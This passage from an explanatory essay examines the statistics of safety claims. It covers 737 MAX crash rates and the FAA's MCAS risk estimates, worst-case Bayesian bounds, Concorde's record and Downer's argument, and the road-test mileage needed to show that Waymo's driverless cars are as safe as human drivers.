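| Fleet's flights so far, at 3.3 a day each | about 210,000 | about 350,000 |
| Fleet's flights so far, at 5 a day each | about 315,000 | about 525,000 |
| Deaths on board | 189 | 157 |

Deliveries were in fact speeding up, so the true numbers of flights may be lower.

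On these figures, the MAX had four to six fatal crashes per million flights when regulators grounded it. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* reports industry officials' rougher estimate of two per million. That seems too low, because it would mean each aircraft had made more than nine flights a day. The previous generation of the 737 had one fatal crash per ten million flights.

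Two crashes in 525,000 flights give only a rough estimate of the crash rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 14 crashes per million flights. Even the low end is five times the rate of the previous generation, so bad luck is not a good explanation. Test flights had almost no chance of revealing the problem, because an aircraft that crashes on five flights in a million has a 99.5% chance of completing a thousand test flights without a crash.

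### How Boeing analysed MCAS

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that pushes the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, becomes too high. The MAX has larger engines than its predecessors, which changed how it handled in some situations. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like an earlier 737 so that airlines could save on pilot training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor gave a falsely high reading of the angle of attack, and MCAS pushed the nose down in response.

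In December 2018 Boeing reviewed its own safety analysis for the FAA. The House committee lists what the review found:

- Engineers had identified a false reading from a single sensor as a possible failure, but left it out of their assessment of single and multiple failures.
- They had finished that assessment before Boeing changed MCAS during flight tests, and they did not repeat it.
- Their table of hazards still gave the preliminary limits on what MCAS could do.
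- They had assumed that repeated false activation would be no worse than a single one.

The engineers considered the case in which one sensor failed and the other then gave a false reading. They judged this combination extremely improbable, so they accepted the risk without testing it in a simulator. In service, a false reading from one sensor was enough to create the danger. Boeing concluded that none of these decisions broke the FAA's rules, and the FAA's draft review in February 2019 also found no violation.

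The rules do not allow a single failure to be catastrophic. A function that one bad sensor could trigger was therefore acceptable only if its failure was graded less severe than catastrophic, and that grade depended on the pilots. A Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system".

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within one second and respond within another three. In a simulator in late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of sharing this with the FAA.

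The severity grade makes an enormous difference to the permitted failure rate. At about 2.2 hours per flight, the fleet had flown roughly a million hours by the second crash. A condition exactly at the limit for its grade would have had this many expected occurrences in that time:

| Severity grade | Limit per flight hour | Expected occurrences in a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 10^-5 | 10 |
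| Hazardous | 10^-7 | 0.1 |
| Catastrophic | 10^-9 | 0.001 |

Two false activations would have been unremarkable at the rate allowed for a major condition, but at the limit for a catastrophic one, the chance of two is about one in two million. The crashes are therefore strong evidence that the severity grade was wrong, but they don't show that sensors failed more often than Boeing expected.

### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

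On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive to remind pilots what to do if the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, starts moving by itself. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA finished calculating the remaining risk on 3 December, using TARAM, its method for estimating the risk to a fleet from a known fault.

The FAA assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. It also assumed that one crew in a hundred would fail to recover from a false activation, even after the directive. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the result: without a repair, 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet. Working backwards from these totals gives

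15.4 ÷ 0.01 = 1,540 false activations

2,921 ÷ 15.4 ≈ 190 deaths per crash

The deaths include some bystanders, since the FAA added five deaths on the ground for every hundred on board.

Published accounts differ on the length of the fleet's life. The House committee gives 30 years, which means a crash every two years. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45 years, or a crash every three years. In either case, the risk was far above the FAA's threshold for action. According to The Columbian, the agency must at least issue a directive when the risk exceeds 0.02.

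Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft at that point. Stephen Dickson, who by then led the agency, called the risk unacceptable but said the FAA had started to act. In written replies to the U.S. House of Representatives, the FAA added that the calculation was only one aid to its decision and that it had already decided to require a redesign of MCAS, which it expected Boeing to have ready by July 2019.

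The decision looks more reasonable over those few months than over the life of the fleet. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, as in Rushby's example, the FAA's estimate amounts to one crash per 28 million hours for a fleet life of 30 years, or one per 42 million for 45 years. From early December to the end of July, a fleet growing at its recent pace would fly about 770,000 hours. The chance of another crash in that time would be 2 or 3%, with three to five expected deaths. This is close to the guideline of three deaths in the FAA's 2025 draft handbook, though the agency may have used a different one in 2018.

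But these figures depend on the assumption about pilots. If one crew in ten failed to recover, the chance of a crash before August would be about one in five. If half failed, it would be about two in three.

The fleet's record suggests that the true share of false activations ending in a crash was much higher than one in a hundred. The FAA's figure of 1,540 false activations equals one per 280,000 to 420,000 hours, so the fleet should have had two to four in its first million hours, and in that time it had two crashes. The FAA's estimate of how often MCAS would activate falsely may have been about right, but its estimate of how often pilots would fail to recover was too low by a factor of perhaps fifty.

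Some of this evidence was available in December. One crash had already happened in about 600,000 flight hours, although the FAA's figures gave only about a 2% chance of any crash in that time. Some mismatch is inevitable, because the FAA makes such calculations after something has gone wrong, but this one was still a good reason to repeat the calculation with a higher failure rate for the pilots.

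The chance that a crew recovers also depends on what else is happening in the cockpit. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, concluded that Boeing had not properly considered the effect of several alarms at once when it made assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to failures. A false angle-of-attack reading can set off alarms as well as MCAS, which makes the problem harder for the crew to diagnose. In reviewing the FAA's method, the National Academies warned that one failure in a sequence often makes the next more likely. A risk estimate based on how crews handle a stabiliser problem by itself would therefore be too low.

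The FAA kept the MAX flying for three days after the second crash, while other countries grounded it, because it thought it had too little data. According to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*, the FAA completed another risk calculation on 12 March, using the most likely explanation of the Ethiopian accident. It grounded the aircraft the next day.

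### Allowing for a wrong claim

The House committee blamed the crashes on faulty assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and an FAA that was too close to the company. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, accepts that such failings may occur, but argues that even without them, the best analysis by the best people cannot give 100% confidence that the probability of an accident is below some tiny number.

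Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), use a simple formula to allow for this. Suppose a manufacturer claims that the probability of a catastrophe per flight is at most L. An assessor gives this claim a probability C of being correct, and is sure that the true value is at most H even if the claim is wrong. The risk on the next flight is then at most

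C × L + (1 − C) × H

With 99% confidence in a claim of 10^-9, and a limit of 10^-3 if the claim is wrong, this gives

0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-5

Almost all of this risk comes from the 1% doubt. If the manufacturer did more analysis and lowered its claim to 10^-12, the risk would still be 10^-5. Reducing the doubt from 1% to 0.1% would cut the risk to about 10^-6. Yet the certification rules set limits for L without requiring a value for C.

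Nobody has measured C or H for airliners. A thousand failure-free test flights show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.003 per flight, so even the 10^-3 in the example needs other evidence. The MAX gives some idea of how bad a wrong claim can be, with about five crashes per million flights, a rate 200 times lower than 10^-3. If H equals that rate and the doubt is 1%, the risk on the next flight is 5 × 10^-8, fifty times the claimed 10^-9. Bishop and colleagues think wrong claims are usually not very dangerously wrong. They want companies and regulators to study how often claims have failed and by how much, which would replace some of these guesses with data.

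### Clean flights and fallback claims

Failure-free service gradually lowers the risk an assessor must allow for. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who is 80% confident in a claim of 10^-5 needs 1,000 failure-free flights before being able to believe even a limit of 10^-4.

A fallback claim, or backup argument, helps before those flights have taken place. Suppose the assessor with 99% confidence in 10^-9 is also 90% sure that, if this claim is wrong, p is still no worse than 10^-5. The risk on the first flight falls to about

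0.01 × (0.9 × 10^-5 + 0.1 × 10^-3) ≈ 1.1 × 10^-6

The same worst-case reasoning as for fault-free software gives the later values:

| Clean flights so far | Worst-case risk on the next flight | With the fallback claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-6 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 × 10^-6 | 4.6 × 10^-7 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 × 10^-7 | 1.2 × 10^-7 |
| 100,000 | 3.8 × 10^-8 | 3.8 × 10^-8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.7 × 10^-9 | 4.7 × 10^-9 |

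The fallback reduces the risk to the first passengers by a factor of nine, but makes no difference after 100,000 flights. Strigini notes that regulators welcome such material, and thinks they are right to, even though a fallback would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

A design change can support a second safety claim to rely on if the first is wrong. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing considered preventing MCAS from activating repeatedly. If pilots can always overcome a single activation, a false sensor reading is survivable even if the claim about the sensors is wrong.

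The table also shows why a good early record should have given little reassurance about the MAX in particular. After 210,000 crash-free flights, the assessor's worst-case risk would have been about 2 × 10^-8, roughly 250 times lower than the MAX's eventual crash rate. The calculation can still be right, because it averages over all the types the assessor would judge in the same way, most of which would be safe. But a type with the MAX's rate, about five crashes per million flights, has a 35% chance of completing 210,000 flights without one.

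### Concorde's 24 years without a fatal accident

The MAX made more flights in its first 17 months than Concorde made in 27 years. Concorde entered service in 1976 and had no fatal accident until 25 July 2000, when an Air France Concorde crashed after take-off from Paris, killing 113 people. Those 24 years without a fatal accident included relatively few flights, because only 14 Concordes ever carried passengers and they flew much less often than ordinary jets.

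Boeing's accident summary for 1959 to 2000 lists one hull loss for Concorde, a rate of 12.05 per million departures, which implies about 83,000 flights. By the 3/b rule, 83,000 flights without a fatal accident support, with 95% confidence, a claim that p is at most 3.6 × 10^-5, or one fatal accident in 28,000 flights. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, puts the total at only about 50,000 flights, which would support a claim of at most one fatal accident in 17,000.

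Both bounds are far from what airlines achieved with other types. For every million departures in the 1990s, scheduled passenger jets had 0.71 accidents that destroyed the aircraft or killed someone. An aircraft with this average rate had a 94% chance of making 83,000 flights without such an accident, and one that was ten times as dangerous had a 55% chance. The clean record therefore did little to distinguish a safe aircraft from a dangerous one.

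One crash then raised Concorde's hull-loss rate from zero to 12.05 per million flights, about 17 times the rate for scheduled jets. An assessor might have started out thinking it equally likely that Concorde's rate was average and that it was ten times worse. After 83,000 flights without a crash, the assessor would have been 63% sure that it was average. With one crash in those flights, the assessor would have been only about 15% sure.

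Even so, a single crash could have been bad luck. The 95% confidence interval for Concorde's true rate runs from about 0.3 to 67 per million flights, so its true rate could still have been average. The crash looks even less surprising by the standard that the British authorities used to work out the one-in-a-billion limit for Concorde. They started from one severe accident per million flight hours, from all causes. If its flights lasted about three hours, Concorde flew about 250,000 hours, and at that rate the chance of at least one severe accident was 22%.

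The MAX is therefore much better evidence of a wrong safety claim than Concorde, because it had two crashes with the same cause in about a million flight hours. With Concorde, the clearer mistake was to treat 24 years without a fatal accident as proof of safety.

### Downer's argument for trusting jetliners

Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, uses Concorde to explain why regulators are usually right about airliners. In his view, tests and calculations cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion, because nobody can know that they match real flying in every way that matters. For example, the FAA tests engines by firing freshly killed birds into them, and engineers still disagree about the right type, number and speed of the birds. Yet most modern airliners have proved about as safe as regulators said they would be.

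Downer argues that regulators actually rely on the service records of earlier aircraft. They look at how the previous design performed, check that the changes will not make it worse, and assume the new type will be about as safe. He compares this to how an army knows the reliability of its rifles.

This works only if designs change slowly. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used fly-by-wire controls and composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners. Slow change also lets the industry learn from its accidents. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, engineers found that stress concentrated at the corners of the aircraft's rectangular windows, a weakness that pressure tests had not revealed. That lesson remained useful because later airliners were still pressurised metal tubes with windows.

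Concorde departed from this tradition in its wings, materials, speed and cruising height. Its engines were also paired in shared housings, which the rules forbid on other airliners and which contributed to the crash. Downer concludes that regulators were wrong about Concorde's safety and should have refused to approve it.

He thinks nuclear regulators are in the same position with every reactor. Only about 400 were operating in 2011, and they differed far more from each other than airliners do, so the record of one reactor is weak evidence of how safe another is. His argument is about the safety of whole reactors, and it does not rule out demonstrating a modest failure probability for one protection system by running tens of thousands of tests.

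Concorde supports the theory less strongly than Downer suggests, because his case that it was less safe rests on a single crash. His stronger evidence is the good record of the many types that did change slowly. That record fits Littlewood and Strigini's view that confidence in a very low failure rate has to exist before testing begins, and a history of slow change is a plausible source of that confidence.

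### The MAX as a test of the argument

Downer wrote before the MAX crashes, so they are a fair test of his theory. The MAX was the thirteenth model in a line that began in 1967, and the FAA approved it by amending the original certificate. The agency told the U.S. House of Representatives that this procedure lets manufacturers "build on successful and safe prior designs" and lets FAA staff concentrate on the changes. This is very close to the process Downer describes, but the MAX crashed at least twenty times as often as the generation before it.

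Downer's theory can be defended on the grounds that it does not imply certainty. If all twelve earlier 737 models had met their safety targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula (k + 1)/(k + 2) would give the thirteenth a 93% chance of doing so. One failure among thirteen models is not surprising. Downer also acknowledges that even modest changes bring some uncertainty, and that subtle differences have sometimes had serious consequences.

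The MAX differed from the previous generation in the respect that mattered. The earlier record covered the parts that Boeing had kept, but it included no flights with the MAX's version of MCAS. Boeing added that software partly to make the MAX feel like the earlier 737 to pilots. The similarity that justified relying on the old record, and on pilots' old training, therefore depended on a new and unproven function.

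This reply defends the theory but makes it harder to use. If every derivative that crashes is judged to have changed too much, no crash can count against the theory. Downer's own examples have this weakness. He treats composite materials as a cautious step because military aircraft had used them, but admits in a footnote that many aviation engineers considered them a radical innovation. Regulators do not have a measure of similarity either. When DeFazio's committee asked how much the new Boeing 777X had in common with its predecessor, the FAA replied that it does not assess proposals by "degree or percentage of commonality".

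Assessors could instead ask what each new function can do to the aircraft if it goes wrong. MCAS could move the stabiliser without pilot action, so it deserved the scrutiny given to a new design, however little code it needed. The A320 software that regulators withdrew in 2025 was also a small improvement to a trusted aircraft, and it too could move a control surface. For such functions, flights by earlier models should not count until there is separate evidence that the new function is safe.

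Inherited designs can also carry old assumptions. The FAA told the U.S. House of Representatives that expected pilot response times came from well-established industry practice but did not account for the full range of pilot experience around the world. Decades of safe flying had made these assumptions look reliable, but provided little evidence of how quickly pilots would respond, because much of that flying was in aircraft where they seldom had to deal with such a failure.

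The MAX also shows that the benefit of learning from an accident depends on how much the fleet flies before the fault is fixed. The FAA knew soon after the Lion Air crash that MCAS needed a redesign. In the months that followed, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the old software, which increased the fleet by about 60%, so flights with the fault became more frequent while Boeing prepared the repair. If the FAA had stopped deliveries in November 2018, the existing 240 aircraft would still have made about three-quarters of the flights that took place before the second crash, so removing the risk required grounding them.

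## Driverless cars: the same arithmetic for learned software

A driverless car has an easier target than an airliner, because human drivers set the standard. Bishop and colleagues mention several possible targets, such as a maximum number of deaths per mile, a fraction of the average for human drivers, or the record of better drivers. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as one demand, matching that average requires a p of about 10^-8. At 30 miles an hour this is roughly 3 × 10^-7 per hour, about 300 times the limit for one catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft.

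Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, worked out in 2016 what it would take to show this by driving. For 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than the average human driver, they needed

2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

No test fleet had driven close to that distance. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the road tests Google presented to the US Congress covered 1.4 million miles. Google would have needed to drive about 200 times as far.

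### What a strong prior saves

Evidence from before the road tests can shorten them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, imagine an assessor who has some confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than the average human driver, with at most one death per 9.2 billion miles. The assessor states almost nothing else. The least favourable prior then puts all the remaining doubt on a car just slightly worse than the average human driver, because that is the unsafe car most likely to get through the test. If b is the human death rate and g is the rate the developers aim for, n miles without a death multiply the odds in favour of the safe car by

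e^((b − g)n)

With 90% prior confidence the odds start at 9 to 1. They must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so

n = ln(19/9) ÷ (1.08 × 10^-8) ≈ 69 million miles

The same formula gives the mileage for other starting points.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death for 95% confidence of matching human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
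| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts at even odds needs almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. One who starts 90% confident needs a quarter of that distance, but only because they already had most of the final 95% confidence before testing began.

That 90% is demanding because it means near-certainty, before the car has driven on a public road, about a death rate that no fleet has come close to demonstrating. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from safety channels that contain no machine learning, such as a simple unit that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They also point out that no number of failure-free miles will let this assessor claim a death rate lower than the original goal.

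The reduction in required miles disappears if anyone dies. With one death, the classical calculation needs 435 million miles to show that the cars match human drivers, and the assessor with the 90% prior needs about 1.6 billion. A death is very unlikely if the car is extremely safe, so the least favourable prior now makes the good car as safe as possible. Zhao and colleagues set that limit at one death in 10^15 miles, to allow for burst tyres and other hardware failures that no software could prevent. A limit of one in 10^12 would reduce the requirement to about 920 million miles. The required mileage therefore depends heavily on this limit, which has no effect when there are no deaths.

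### What the largest fleet has shown

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi fleet in the United States. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its reported rate of 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in early July and reached about 360 million by early December.

Kalra and Paddock's figure assumes that nobody dies, however, and human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Each death raises the distance needed:

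| Deaths so far | Highest death rate consistent with 271.3 million miles, per 100 million (95% confidence) | Miles needed to show a rate of 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Waymo's main comparison combines fatal crashes with those that cause serious injury. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer of these than human drivers would have had over the same 220 million miles, up to March. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the difference as 45 crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had about 48 and Waymo about three, so no more than about three of Waymo's crashes were fatal. If even one person died, neither the June mileage nor the likely December mileage is enough to show that the cars match the average human driver on deaths.

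The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because human drivers injure people far more often than they kill them. Working backwards from Alvarez's differences and the percentages gives these approximate counts:

| Crashes over 220 million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% |
| An airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% |

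Chance cannot explain the gap, even though three crashes is a small number. An observed count of three has a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is at least 80%. Three months later, Waymo put the reduction at 95% for serious crashes and still at 82% for all injury crashes.

A peer-reviewed analysis of 56 million Waymo miles also found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison covering about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then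 You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception in its headline. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

### What the comparison depends on

These percentages depend heavily on the benchmark for human drivers. In an older edition of Waymo's figures, its cars had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.88 in San Francisco. The reduction was still larger in San Francisco, at 89% against 72% in Phoenix, because the human benchmark was 7.91 in San Francisco and only 2.04 in Phoenix. An error in the benchmark would affect the result more than a few extra crashes would.

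Waymo uses benchmarks for surface streets, whereas the national figure of 1.09 deaths covers every kind of road. Matching the national average would therefore not show that the cars match human drivers on the streets where they drive.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but its cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger. A car with a human driver always has at least one person in it who could be injured. Some of the reduction in injuries may therefore come from cars being empty, although this would not explain fewer injuries to pedestrians.

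Crash counts can include crashes that the driving software did not cause. In June 2026 an SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, and the SUV's driver was hospitalised with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. A month later in Miami Beach, another car hit a cyclist and pushed the bicycle into a stationary Waymo, according to a second report from The Machine Record. Both were reported to the regulator as Waymo crashes with serious injuries. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers are fair in this respect, because they ignore fault on both sides. But an assessor who wants to know how often the driving software fails should leave such crashes out, and the resulting rate can't be compared with a human rate that includes blameless drivers.

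The miles driven so far support the claim that these cars, in these cities, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They do not yet support a similar claim about deaths, and they provide little evidence about places with different roads or weather.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, consider counting miles impractical for rare crashes, even in simulation. They propose that independent testers make dangerous events more common in simulated traffic and then correct for the higher frequency. If a risky cut-in happens once in 10,000 miles and the simulator produces one every mile, each resulting crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. This could greatly reduce the driving needed, but the accuracy of the result depends on how realistically the simulator's other drivers behave. Littlewood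 and Strigini had the same worry about simulated flight.

### No floor for learned software

The survival floor in earlier sections came from P0, the probability that software contains no dangerous fault. Engineers can at least argue for a high P0 in software they write themselves, but not in a driverless car, which relies on machine learning to see. To make the car recognise pedestrians, developers adjust the numbers inside a network until its answers match a large set of labelled examples, rather than writing rules. They have no complete specification against which to prove the result correct.

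Such software also makes mistakes in practice. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* cites an evaluation that tested 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets and found persistent errors in every detector. The paper's own analysis assumes that p cannot be zero.

Bishop and colleagues see one way to keep P0. A monitor that detects a fixed obstacle and brakes could be simple enough to be fault-free, and in a mine or a factory it might cover most of the hazards. They don't expect this to work on public roads, where dangerous situations are often hard to recognise and a car that stopped in every doubtful case would never reach its destination. A monitor's value also depends on the driving software, because retraining that software will change the kinds of dangerous situations the car gets into, and the monitor may handle the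 new ones less well.

What remains is quasi-fault-freeness, or confidence that p is below some small bound, and the floor it gives falls as the distance grows. In their 2022 example, Bishop and colleagues take an assessor who is 80% sure that the accident rate is at most 10^-8 per kilometre. Test cars drive 10,000 kilometres a month each. After 100 vehicle-months they have covered a million kilometres, and the expected number of accidents at the bound is

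10^-8 × 100 × 10,000 = 0.01

This is small enough to ignore if the assessor wants a 90% chance of no accident, so for that long the assessor can treat the car as if it might be fault-free. The confidence horizon formula then gives three times the past operation. One car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third make 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39 vehicle-months of operation, or 4.3 months for the nine cars.

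The approximation does not last much longer:

| Distance | Vehicle-months | Lower limit on the chance of no accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million km | 100 | 79.2% |
| 10 million km | 1,000 | 72.4% |
| 100 million km | 10,000 | 29.4% |
| 437 million km (Waymo to June 2026) | 43,700 | 1.0% |

Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about a million kilometres a day. To keep the loss as small over ten billion kilometres, the assessor would need a bound of 10^-12 per kilometre, which nobody could justify for learned software.

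A large fleet of cars will have fatal crashes even if the cars are acceptably safe. A car whose true rate is exactly 10^-8 fatal crashes per kilometre has about a 10% chance of one in its first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance within 70 million. Under the fault-freeness argument, a single crash destroys all confidence. Bishop and colleagues think this is right for a crash in the first 100,000 kilometres, because it would be a very strong warning, but wrong for a mature fleet. Once a fleet has had many crashes, ordinary statistics can measure the rate. In 2022 they had no method for the stage in between, when there have been only a few crashes. Waymo is now roughly at that stage for deaths.

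### New versions and new cities

The calculations so far treat all miles as if one car had driven them in one place. Liu and colleagues note that Waymo served ten US cities by early 2026, with London to follow. Its software also changes. Under the strict rule for "proven in use" evidence, every change would restart the count. With monthly software changes, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would collect about 17 million miles per version. Even with no deaths, that would support only a claim of at most 17 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate.

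*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using what the assessor knew about the old system as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. The approach is tempting because throwing away the old record seems wasteful when the new version is probably better.

Suppose, for example, that the old system has a 90% chance of being practically faultless and a 10% chance of having a fault that makes it fail once in 1,000 demands. The new system has the same odds, but its possible fault causes a failure only once in 10,000 demands. After 5,000 clean demands, an assessor who uses the old system's prior is 99.9% sure that the new system is practically faultless, but the correct figure is 94%. The new system's milder fault is less dangerous, but it is also much more likely to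 go undetected during the test.

Zhao and colleagues deal with the problem by adding one more number, the assessor's confidence that the car is no worse in the new city, or in its new version, than before. Take the assessor with the 90% prior, 69 million clean miles in the first city, and 99% confidence that the second city is no worse. The least favourable prior then contains three possibilities, and the evidence changes their weights like this:

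| Possibility | Before any driving | After 69 million miles in the old city | After 19 million more in the new city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times safer than human drivers in both cities | 89% | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| Slightly worse than human drivers in both | 10% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| Almost perfect in the old city, slightly worse than human drivers in the new one | 1% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

With 1% doubt about the new city, the assessor therefore needs 19 million more miles. With no doubt, the old record would carry over in full and no new miles would be needed. With 20% doubt, the requirement is about 170 million miles, more than twice what the first city needed, because the assessor had 90% confidence in the design there and has only the weaker belief that the second city is probably no worse. At that level of doubt, more driving in the old city hardly helps, because the requirement never falls below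 about 160 million miles.

An even longer failure-free record in the first city can reduce confidence in the car's safety in the second. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives examples in which the assessor is 95% confident that the second city is no worse. In these examples, the old record helps most at around 500 million miles, then begins to count against the car in the new city. An almost perfect car would produce a failure-free record of that length, and the assessor's assumptions do not rule out a car that is almost perfect in one city and poor in the next. A long record alone is not a sensible reason to believe that the car is like this. The result shows that "probably no worse" is too vague to support a strong claim, and that the assessor should explain why the second city is probably no worse.

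Salako and colleagues describe several possible reasons. If engineers add a safety monitor and change nothing else, the new system should fail only on demands where the old one also failed. If they use a better development process, the new system is likely to be better, but it might not be. If testers deliberately included more of the situations that cause failures, ordinary service should be safer than the test. Retraining a network fits none of these well, because it can correct one mistake and introduce others in situations that the old network handled correctly.

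The most recent work, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), applies the method to a car that has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer, when difficult situations make up 9% of the total instead of 14%. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter situations replace about 120 summer ones. The paper keeps the software fixed and leaves updates to later work, although updates are probably the harder problem for driverless cars.

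### Repairs that may not work

Bishop derived his limit on the number of accidents by assuming that each repair had a fixed chance of permanently removing a fault. But he and his colleagues warn that repeated repairs to learned software might only move p up and down without clear improvement.

Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, and Waymo finished installing corrective software on 17 November 2025. A year later the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents came after the correction, though Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. The fault clearly remained, although the rate of incidents per mile may have fallen, since the fleet was growing.

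In June 2026, a separate recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A count of crashes would not include either problem, but an assessor who knew about them would have good reason to lower the prior, even if neither injured anyone.

### Records without the type of failure

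A record that includes every failure can also mislead if it has too little detail about each one. For example, a safety monitor that either lets the car proceed or intervenes can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* compares an assessor who knows only that a failure occurred with one who also knows which kind it was.

Before the first failure, an assessor who can identify the type of failure needs the same number of correct decisions for the same confidence as one who cannot. After one failure, the numbers can differ greatly. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before it fails. An assessor who does not know the type of failure then needs roughly 10 billion more to return to 95% confidence. One who does know needs about 10 trillion more, even after assuming that both kinds of failure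 have some minimum probability.

Without that assumption, the second assessor can never regain confidence in the monitor after a missed danger. The least favourable prior can then be one in which a good monitor sometimes raises false alarms but never misses a danger, so a single miss proves the monitor is bad. If the record shows only "a failure", the same event is consistent with a good monitor that occasionally fails.

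The assessor with the vaguer record also used a worst-case method, but still reached too optimistic a conclusion. The method guarantees a cautious answer only for the evidence and model it is given. When the types are unknown, it is safer to repeat the calculation for every possible combination of types and keep the lowest result.

Recording the type is not always easy. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the braking, and the result depends on their model of how other road users would have reacted.

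### Learned functions in aircraft

In aviation, the obstacle to learned software is development assurance, because machine learning undermines the established methods for verifying conventional software, as Bishop and colleagues point out. The effect depends on the software level. Level E has no objectives to meet, so it makes no difference whether the software was programmed or trained. Level A adds tests of individual conditions, which are useful for a program full of written decisions, but a neural network has few such decisions. Its behaviour comes from learned numbers, so tests could exercise every line of its code without revealing much about how it will respond to an unfamiliar input. For a learned function that could cause a catastrophe, a manufacturer would therefore need another kind of evidence, or a conventional backup that is simple enough to deserve a high P0 and can keep the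 aircraft flying.
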